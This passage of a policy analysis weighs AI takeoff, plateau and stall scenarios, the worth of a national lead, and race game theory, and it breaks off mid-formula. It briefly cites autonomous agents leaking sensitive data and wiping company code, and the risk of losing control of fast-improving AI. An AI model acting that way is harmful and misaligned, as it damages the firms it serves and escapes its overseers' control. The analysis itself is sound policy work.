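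Cunningham and colleagues also describe how rapid early progress could slow. Suppose training a model has two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing needed for that step, the total falls by only half. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. They call the result a growth spurt, and for a year or so it could look just like the beginning of a takeoff.

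AI progress might also keep accelerating in algorithms, coding and mathematics but be slow in work that is harder to check. METR's November results are consistent with this. AI research could then advance rapidly while a country's economy changed at an ordinary pace.

### What could cause a stall

AI capability would plateau near today's level only if gains from both larger training runs and better algorithms stopped soon. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR had little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

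If investors pulled out, AI progress could slow because companies would have less computing power both for training bigger models and for finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

For now, growing revenue is funding more computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculated that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. No industry can keep that up for long. But even if a major spender cut back, as many fund managers in the Bank of America survey expected, existing data centres would keep running and supporting research, so a financial shock might bring an early plateau instead of a stall.

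Shortages of electricity or memory chips could limit the growth of computing power even if funding continued. An AI processor needs fast memory beside it, so a shortage of memory limits the number of processors manufacturers can deliver. Such shortages are more likely to slow growth than to end it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that fell to 1.5-fold, companies would still have 50% more computing power after a year.

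A safety pause could stop progress fastest, because it only takes a decision. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. But a company that pauses keeps its chips, staff and models, and can start again within weeks. If it pauses alone, its rivals carry on. A pause would produce a lasting stall only if all the leading developers joined and something enforced it. A pause negotiated by governments would count as a strategy, like the joint ban on AGI discussed earlier, so a planner should leave it out of the odds.

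### Why a forecast date is not a probability

AI Futures has changed its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) left their dates nearly unchanged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but admitted that their main method had serious weaknesses. They weren't sure what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

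METR's report on Anthropic then led the forecasters to expect much earlier dates. Before that, Kokotajlo, the member most inclined to early dates, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

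Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The forecast of a 2027 arrival therefore depends heavily on how much AI will speed up research from here, and Anthropic has redacted the best evidence on that.

A government that accepted the forecast still couldn't use it as the probability of takeoff, because the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. It also predicts only a superhuman AI researcher, and a takeoff would require that researcher's discoveries to speed up further AI progress enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance of no deliberate slowdown, a 55% chance in that case of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and a 60% chance that such a system would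 then set off a takeoff. The chance of reaching takeoff by this route is 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.264, or about 26%.

A median also doesn't show what a forecaster believes about later dates. Two forecasters can both give 2030 as their median date for takeoff, even if one is nearly certain it will happen by 2035 and the other thinks there is a 40% chance it never will. They would give a government very different advice about a plateau.

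### Updating the odds

Suppose a government starts with hypothetical probabilities of 0.3 for takeoff, 0.5 for a plateau and 0.2 for a stall. Its signpost is that benchmark scores stay on their recent trend for another year. It estimates the probability of this, also hypothetical, as 0.6 if takeoff is coming, 0.4 if a plateau is and 0.1 if a stall is.

When the year ends with scores still on trend, the government updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each path's starting probability by the chance of seeing this signpost on that path. The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each one by 0.40 gives new probabilities that add up to 1.

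| Path | Starting probability | Chance of the signpost | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Plateau | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Stall | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The evidence nearly rules out a stall, since the signpost was six times as likely before a takeoff as before a stall, and four times as likely before a plateau. It barely distinguishes a takeoff from a plateau. The probability of a takeoff rises by half, but only because the probability of a stall falls by the same amount. The probability of a plateau stays at 0.50, still slightly higher than that of a takeoff.

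The government could easily count the same evidence twice. METR's horizons, Epoch's index and Anthropic's version of that index all depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, so a model that is good at such tasks will do well on all three. If the government treated a second index as independent evidence and repeated the calculation, it would raise its probability of takeoff to 57% without having learned much.

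A signpost that separates the two paths shifts the odds much more. Suppose the government next watches for an event that has a 50% chance of happening before a takeoff, 10% before a plateau and 5% before a stall. If it happens, the probability of a takeoff rises from 45% to 81%. If it doesn't, the probability of a takeoff falls to 31% and that of a plateau rises to 62%.

### Signposts for takeoff or plateau

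| Signpost | Before a takeoff | Before a plateau | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace of progress compared with 2024–25 | Keeps rising, with no faster growth in computing power or staff | Settles near its current level or falls back | About 1.9 times |
| Gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index | Passes 15% and stays there | Levels off below 15% | About 9%, from Cunningham and colleagues |
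| Length of real research task that agents finish 80% of the time | Doubles every few months | Grows slowly while benchmark scores rise | 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, from Naam |
| Tests of AI designed by AI | METR's staff regularly find them useful | Useful ones remain rare | None useful |
| Source of major algorithmic advances | AI systems working alone | People using AI as an assistant | Mostly people with AI help |

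Anthropic's pace of progress is the most informative of these if METR can keep measuring it. Progress could double for a year in either a growth spurt or the beginning of a takeoff. A spurt should fade once AI has made the improvements that are easiest for it, whereas a takeoff should raise the pace to three or four times the old rate. Which algorithms are improving also matters. AI can quickly test a way to run a model more cheaply, but testing a new model design is slow and expensive. Repeated AI-led advances in model design would therefore be stronger evidence of takeoff than further cuts in running costs.

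OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before developers teach it to reason through problems or follow instructions. Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company divides text into units in its own way. In the OpenAI data that *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training, so a government watching perplexity alone would have missed it.

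## Working out what a lead is worth on each path

A four-month lead in AI could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how fast AI is improving. To know how far apart two countries are, a government has to know both the lag, or catch-up time, and how much the leader gained in those four months.

Simple growth models show how much this matters. Each represents capability as a single number and assumes that the follower repeats the leader's progress exactly four months later. The results are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real capability has many dimensions and real followers take shortcuts.

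### The arithmetic of a lag

Suppose capability doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizons. A leader four months ahead then has twice the follower's capability. With a lead of L months, the ratio is always 2^(L/4).

On a plateau, the same four-month lead is worth less every year. Suppose capability follows an S-shaped curve, doubling every four months at first and then approaching a ceiling. When the leader is halfway to the ceiling, the follower is a third of the way there, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable. A year later they are at 89% and 80% of the ceiling, and a year after that at 98% and 97%. The follower is still four months behind, but the difference in capability would be hardly noticeable. In a stall, the leader stops and the follower catches up four months later.

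For a takeoff, one simple model makes capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the curve shoots up to infinity. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

(T − t + L) / (T − t).

With a four-month lag, the formula gives 16/12, or 1.33, a year before T, and 5/1, or 5, one month before. At T, it divides by zero and fails. A shortage of chips or electricity, or problems that can be solved only through lengthy experiments, would slow progress before then, but the model doesn't predict when.

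| Path | Model of capability | Leader's capability divided by follower's, with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Flat once gains stop | 1 from four months after gains stop |
| Steady growth | Doubles every four months | 2 at all times |
| Plateau | S-shaped curve with a ceiling | 1.5 halfway to the ceiling, 1.11 a year later, 1.02 after two years |
| Takeoff | Proportional to 1/(T − t) | 1.33 a year before T, 2 four months before, 5 one month before |

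A year before T, the lead looks smaller than it does under steady doubling, because capability still takes six months to double. The ratio at that point is 1.33, and the plateau curve passes through the same value four months after its halfway point. A government that measured 1.33 and concluded that leads no longer mattered could therefore be right, or it could be a year away from a takeoff. It would learn more from whether the ratio was rising or falling.

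The takeoff model also limits the lead. If nothing interferes, the follower reaches T four months after the leader. The value of being first therefore depends on what the leader can do in those four months that the follower can't later undo.

### How long the lag is now

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's 2026 essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three. If capability doubles every four months, the old gap was a factor of 8 to 11 and the new one is about 1.4 to 1.7.

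Graylin doesn't say where either estimate comes from, and his supporting evidence is mixed. Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year scored within a few per cent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. But when scores are close to a test's maximum, a few per cent can hide several months of progress. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese, which may reflect their price more than their capability. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic came largely from such models, so the gap between the best existing systems could be longer than the gap between the best released ones.

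Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. For a country that only wants to use AI, the relevant lag is how long it takes for a good enough model to become free. Graylin reports that Alibaba's small Qwen models, which run on an iPhone, perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier. If progress plateaus, waiting a year to get a model almost free would be an excellent bargain.

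Followers can shorten the lag by copying. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have studied what they call adversarial distillation. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) summarises their findings that Chinese developers gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities, partly to make up for the computing power that export controls deny them. Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and that American laboratories distil one another's models too.

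Distillation works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model. A company that kept its best system for its own research would stop rivals from distilling it, and in a takeoff it would have a strong reason to do so. Today's lag may therefore be a poor guide to the lag in a takeoff.

Theft would still be possible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a capable state's highest-priority operations. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take much longer than a few months. A thief who takes the weights closes the gap immediately, but only for that version of the model. The thief still needs the chips to run it and the skill to improve it. If capability is doubling every four months and the thief can't improve the stolen model,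 the thief will be a factor of two behind four months later. A stolen model that could do AI research would be worth much more, because it might put the thief on the same takeoff curve as its owner.

### From a better model to national power

A lead in AI capability makes a country powerful only after four steps. Firms and agencies have to deploy the better model, industry has to turn its output into goods and weapons, the armed forces have to adopt those, and the result has to overcome the rival's defenses. If each step had a 70% chance of success (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since an AI system that could redesign a factory might also speed up military planning, but a country can still lose its lead at any of them.

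Deployment can fail for lack of chips, since a country needs them to run a model as well as to train it. It can also fail because organisations aren't ready. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The paper also lists agents leaking sensitive data and wiping out companies' code. A firm that has had such an accident is likely to deploy AI more slowly, however good the next model is.

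Industry is a harder constraint, because better designs still need factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a country with excellent software might still be unable to build weapons quickly. China's industry is strong. By Graylin's count, the country accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined.

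Armed forces then have to trust the system enough to use it. Graylin says American certification for work at the secret level can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a version of Claude that was 20 months old. Suppose the United States is four months ahead but takes 12 months to certify a model, while China takes six (an invented figure). American forces would then be using models 12 months behind the American frontier, while Chinese forces would be only ten months behind it. China would have the better model in the field even though its laboratories trail. Washington could waive the tests in an emergency, but it would be sending unreliable systems into combat.

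The rival's defences may be the hardest obstacle. To dominate a nuclear power, a leader would have to stop it from retaliating, which means finding and disabling missiles and submarines designed to survive an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might make these weapons much easier to find. But AI might also help the defender hide them, or repair its networks faster than an attacker can break in, and nobody yet knows which side gains more. The attempt would be dangerous even if it seemed likely to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rapid advances could by themselves raise the odds of a war between great powers.

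A country can also lose influence while its technology improves, for instance if other governments come to depend on a rival's cheaper systems. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes offers a framework for explaining how AGI could either strengthen or weaken each of the two superpowers. Allowing for losses is useful because a calculation that counts only a lead's possible benefits will always favour a sprint.

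### Could a lead be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay on AI found readers in Washington, wrote that "superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage." The argument for such claims is that if AI can do most or all human work, its owner can run vast numbers of AI workers at once to speed up research, economic growth and government decisions. A country that is far ahead in technology and wealth can then build far better weapons. To gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the leader must also become strong enough to dominate all its rivals together.

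The argument is most persuasive when AI is improving AI, because rivals then have the least time to respond. A superintelligent system might also get around the obstacles above by finding shortcuts that no human planner has thought of, such as a new kind of weapon.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the gap would become large enough for the leading country to dominate its rivals. They compare AI progress to a staircase of capability levels. Dominating a rival may take a lead of many steps, such as level 30 against level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that a country that reaches a certain step can dominate everyone below it, including a rival only one step down.

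On an invented scale where each level is a doubling of capability, 15 levels would be a factor of about 33,000. If capability doubled every four months, the follower would have to be five years behind to trail by that much. In the takeoff model, a four-month lag produces a gap of that size only about five minutes before T, long after the formula has stopped being believable. A smaller gap might be enough for a decisive advantage, but the example shows how much the case for one depends on the last, least understood stretch of the curve.

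There are also reasons to expect followers to stay close. If each further gain at the frontier takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than leading, and distillation and theft make it easier still. A desperate rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that improvements in algorithms might not face these diminishing returns. If an AI system finds a more efficient way to train its successor, and the successor does the same, the leader could pull away quickly.

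Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country can hold a decisive advantage only if it controls the system that provides it. A faster takeoff leaves less time to test each new system, so the conditions that produce the largest lead also make loss of control more likely. This is a strong objection, but its weight depends on the odds of losing control. A 10% chance would slightly reduce the value of winning, while at 60% the most likely result of coming first would be a catastrophe. They don't estimate the odds, and conclude only that the expected benefits of racing should be modestly lower.

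Graylin goes further and suggests that decisive strategic advantage may be an illusion. He expects progress to continue without a finish line, with competitors able to copy it, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. That monopoly was a bigger lead than anyone now has in AI, yet the United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. The comparison has limits, because an atomic bomb can't design a better bomb, but it shows that a country may be unwilling to use an advantage while it lasts. Graylin argues that a first mover in superintelligence would have to launch an all-out attack with an untested system, or its lead could disappear within weeks or months.

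His evidence from the AI market is weaker. He notes that in 2025 the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Both companies are American, so this doesn't show how quickly China can catch up. And we would expect several firms to be closely matched at this stage whether or not a takeoff is coming.

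### When a lead feeds on itself

A lead might also become decisive through wealth, over years instead of months. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gap in quality changes each year by

λ × (gap in quality) + β × (gap in use).

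The number λ (lambda) is the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks by itself. If λ is negative, imitation closes the gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, and the gap grows. β (beta) measures how much a country improves its AI by using it, for example by learning from the data that use generates.

The gap can therefore grow even when λ is negative. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use leads to better AI, and if this loop is stronger than the forces closing the gap, the leader pulls away. When chips are plentiful and both gaps tend to close by themselves, this happens if

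β × ρ > λ × λᵤ,

where ρ (rho) is the effect of better AI on its use and λᵤ is the rate at which the gap in use changes by itself. In one of Sytsma's examples, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both rates of closing are −0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead fades. In another, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both rates are −0.2, which gives 0.81 against 0.04, and the lead grows. If chips run short, a similar loop can work through money, as the leader spends its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford.

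Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different parameter values. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, while in about a fifth the two economies converged. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the values he chose. He drew λ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed from the start that better AI builds better AI. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the 82 gaps that arose without that assumption, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware. No data exist for some of the other parameters, including β and ρ.

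The simulations also assume that AI can fully replace human labour, works reliably and stays under control. Even so, the hundredfold gaps driven by self-improving AI took about ten years on average to appear. A follower would have far more time to respond to such a lead than it would have on the takeoff curve a month before T.

### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments worry too much about who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he looks at general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which nearly every industry can use. Such a technology affects national power only once people put it to work, as he explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. The country that adopts it most widely therefore gains the most.

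The theory Ding opposes holds that a new technology matters most early on, when one country can briefly monopolise a fast-growing industry. Ding told ITIF (2024), a technology policy think tank, that the real contest lasts decades, as countries compete to spread advances from their best firms and universities to everyone else, including small businesses.

His first case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. Cotton textiles were the fast-growing new industry, but Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that Britain got ahead of France and the Netherlands through the more gradual spread of iron machinery and mechanisation across its economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in chemicals, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through far more of its factories. According to *Tomorrow's Electricity*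 (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan's dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors would let it overtake the United States, which it never did.

If Ding is right, a few months' lead in invention is worth little on a plateau. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises output by half wherever people use it. A country that gets AI four months early but uses it in only a fifth of its economy produces 10% more each year than it would without AI. A country that gets it later but uses it in two-fifths produces 20% more, and keeps that advantage for as long as the difference in use lasts.

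The theory doesn't automatically favour China, though many people who recommend diffusion have China in mind. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that assessments of China's rise pay too much attention to its ability to produce new advances. Graylin sees China pulling ahead in diffusion, and notes that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million users a day and that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times. Those figures show how far Chinese AI has spread, but not whether it has made Chinese or foreign firms more productive, which is what Ding's theory is about.

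A takeoff may not resemble any of his cases. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories around it. AI might help with that kind of redesign, which electricity couldn't do. It can already write much of the software that connects it to a firm's records, and a more capable system might also train the staff and reorganise the work. Steam engines and machine tools also didn't invent their own successors in a matter of months. If AI does, the first country to have it could move far ahead before diffusion had made much difference.

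This objection is weaker for work that AI can't do by thinking. Someone still has to build power stations, approve medicines and persuade cautious hospital boards. If most of the benefit depends on this kind of work, a takeoff in the laboratory could still lead to a slow contest outside it, and Ding's three cases would again be the best guide. Three cases are limited evidence for a law of history, but the opposing theory also has to account for them.

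### How the loser of a sprint might pull ahead

Brian Jackson's RAND paper builds on Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of using it. He borrows colleagues' idea of an AI pentathlon, in which countries compete in five events: developing AGI, adopting AI across their economies, building the systems the rest of the world uses, applying AI in their armed forces and intelligence services, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. A country could win the first event and do badly in the others.

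Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine as people connect autonomous agents to already complicated systems. Success in the marathon then depends on the benefit left after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. His possible futures range from small, occasional incidents to damage that greatly exceeds the benefits. Between these extremes, a country that handles accidents slightly better can overtake one that got the technology first, as in his example of a runner-up whose losses are 5% lower than the winner's.

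His figures are notional and he doesn't show the arithmetic, but an invented example can illustrate it. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and causes the winner 90 a year in damage, for a net gain of 10. The runner-up starts two years later, when the winner has already accumulated 20. Its damage is 5% lower, at 85.5, so it gains 14.5 a year. That closes the gap by 4.5 a year, and the runner-up overtakes the winner about four and a half years after starting.

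If AI is safer and does only 20 in damage a year, the winner gains 80 a year and the runner-up 81. The runner-up would need 160 years to make up the same two-year delay. Jackson recognises that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage, but the example shows how much less. A 5% advantage in handling damage can decide the contest only when damage consumes most of the benefit.

When damage slightly exceeds the benefit, resilience can determine whether a country gains from AI. If the benefit is 100 a year and the winner's damage is 102, the winner loses 2 every year, and winning the sprint only makes those losses start sooner. The runner-up, whose greater resilience limits its damage to 96.9, gains 3.1 a year.

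Countries that never entered the sprint may do well too, because they have no development costs to recover and can learn from other countries' mistakes. But they may suffer from cyberattacks or failures caused by other countries' AI before they benefit from AI themselves, which is why Jackson thinks followers may need resilience even more than sprinters do.

His argument assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same technology. That is reasonable on a plateau, where Chinese firms already follow within months and publish what they build. In a takeoff, the winner might use its lead to keep the technology from everyone else, and the runner-up would then never benefit from its lower costs.

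## Allowing for the rival's reply

A sprint can be a good bet against a rival that carries on as before and a bad one once the rival responds. Suppose the United States scores reaching superintelligence first at +100, China reaching it first at −100 and a catastrophe at −300, with 0 for a world in which neither country sprints. (All these numbers are invented.) If the United States sprints and China doesn't react, the United States has a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The sprint is worth

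0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × (−300) = 60.

If China starts its own sprint in response, both countries cut safety testing to keep up with each other. The chance of a catastrophe rises to 30%, and the United States now has a 45% chance of winning against China's 25%. The same sprint is worth

0.45 × 100 + 0.25 × (−100) + 0.30 × (−300) = −70.

Holding back is also dangerous. If China sprints alone, with the same 90% chance of winning and 10% chance of catastrophe, the United States has an expected payoff of 0.90 × (−100) + 0.10 × (−300) = −120. The right choice therefore depends on what China will do and how much American policy can change that.

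### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

If China's scores mirror America's, the example is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing brings 60 instead of 0, and if the other races, it brings −70 instead of −120. So both race and get −70, although both would have preferred to hold back and get 0. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as

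racing alone > both holding back > both racing > holding back alone.

In a *trust game*, also known as a coordination game or stag hunt, the top two change places:

both holding back > racing alone > both racing > holding back alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, and illustrates this with the scores in the last column below.

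| United States | China | US score in the prisoner's dilemma above | US score in Katzke and Futerman's trust game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 60 | 2 |
| Races | Races | −70 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | −120 | 0 |

Game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both countries to race. The trust game has two, one where both race and one where both hold back, because each country does best by doing what it expects its rival to do.

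The two games call for different diplomacy. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking an agreement even if it is sure the other will comply, so the agreement needs penalties. In a trust game, each country will keep the agreement as long as it can see that the other is doing the same, so inspectors might be enough.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), the best-known model of an AI race, leaves out the option of holding back. Every team races and decides only how much safety to give up.

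Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work as intended rather than cause a disaster. Safety slows the team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

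Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ set at 2, a difference in capability can matter twice as much as abandoning all safety. In that case, the formulas in the report give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, a 33% chance if each knows only its own, and a 42% chance if each knows both capabilities.

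With full information, the leader knows its lead over the runner-up and needs to give up enough safety that the runner-up has no reason to cut corners and overtake it. With full enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more means no danger. Teams that know nothing can't tell whether they are close, and taking extra risk would gain them little on average.

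The chance of disaster also depends on enmity and the number of teams. Halving the enmity reduces the 33% to 19% and the 42% to 23%. With full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the chance to between 60% and 67%, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest merging projects and building trust between nations.

Their finding about information relies on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In real research, a weaker team may get lucky and find the crucial idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck by letting a higher score raise a country's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They call a race *decisive* if a small advantage in performance greatly raises that chance.

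When countries learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, in which case the laggard has little hope and both can relax. Or they may find that they are close, and cut safety drastically to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is larger in most races, so it is usually safer for both countries to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. The exception is highly decisive races, where secrecy is safer.

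It isn't clear which kind of race AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology is a version of an existing one, because everyone can see what it takes to win. Publishing capabilities could be dangerous if superintelligence mainly requires bigger versions of today's models, but it should help if superintelligence depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

A country can also race against a rival that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's remark, reported in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

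*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, includes two opposing views on how to respond to this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI in which governments misjudge each other, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners. The Emery-Xu model gives Kreps some support on transparency but none on speed, since countries in the model go faster by giving up safety.

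### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), again treats racing as a choice. Two countries each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. The loser may still do well, because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

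At the same pace, each country has a 50% chance of winning. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and a trust game if c is larger than the left side. The left side is what a country gains, on average, by being the only one to accelerate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and winning is worth 60 more than losing, so the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. A small change in c is enough to change which game the countries are playing.

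| Outcome for one country | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone | 72 | 67 |
| Both keep to the normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 55 |
| Keeps to the normal pace alone | 48 | 43 |

A country gains 2 by breaking an agreement in the middle column and loses 3 by doing so in the last column. No government can estimate the expected harm from an AI catastrophe that precisely, so two well-informed officials could easily disagree about which game they are in.

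Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes, because Abraham and colleagues assume that the full cost falls on both countries as soon as one accelerates. When the other joins in, it improves its chance of winning and adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two countries accelerating were more dangerous than one, as seems likely, since each would be under more pressure to skip tests. They also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which makes an agreement look easier than it would be between Washington and Beijing.

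A longer version of the game adds time. In each round, there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and the countries then collect whatever their current AI earns. Each sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. Call G the amount a country earns per round at the normal pace minus what it would earn by accelerating alone. An agreement to keep to the normal pace is stable if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < G.

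With c at 10, the bracket equals 2. If there is a 10% chance of AGI each round, G has to be only a little over 0.2. At 50% it has to be more than 2, and at 80% more than 8. When AGI seems close, ordinary profits have little time to add up, so only a large advantage in those profits will keep a country from racing.

Long timelines don't always help, though. A country at the frontier might earn more in the meantime by accelerating, which would make G negative. With c at 15 and G at −1, the agreement holds only if the chance of AGI in each round is above 25%. Otherwise catastrophe is too remote to outweigh the steady profits from going faster. The frontier companies' rapidly growing revenue suggests that G may be negative for them. For a whole country, G could be positive if Ding is right that nations gain more from spreading a technology than from inventing it.

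Abraham and colleagues also look at countries that change pace in response to each other. These responses make agreements easier to sustain if each country can detect the other's cheating.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

In the RAND model, a country has no reason to hold back once a rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) change this by making the danger depend on how carefully the winner worked. A country that pauses might still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is safe. This lets them calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a self-interested country would pause.

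Each country either races or pauses, and five quantities determine what it can expect:

- The capability gap, Δ (delta), is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), determines how much luck affects who wins.
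- The safety level, s, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if that country wins. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A country's expected value is

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (chance of losing) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C],

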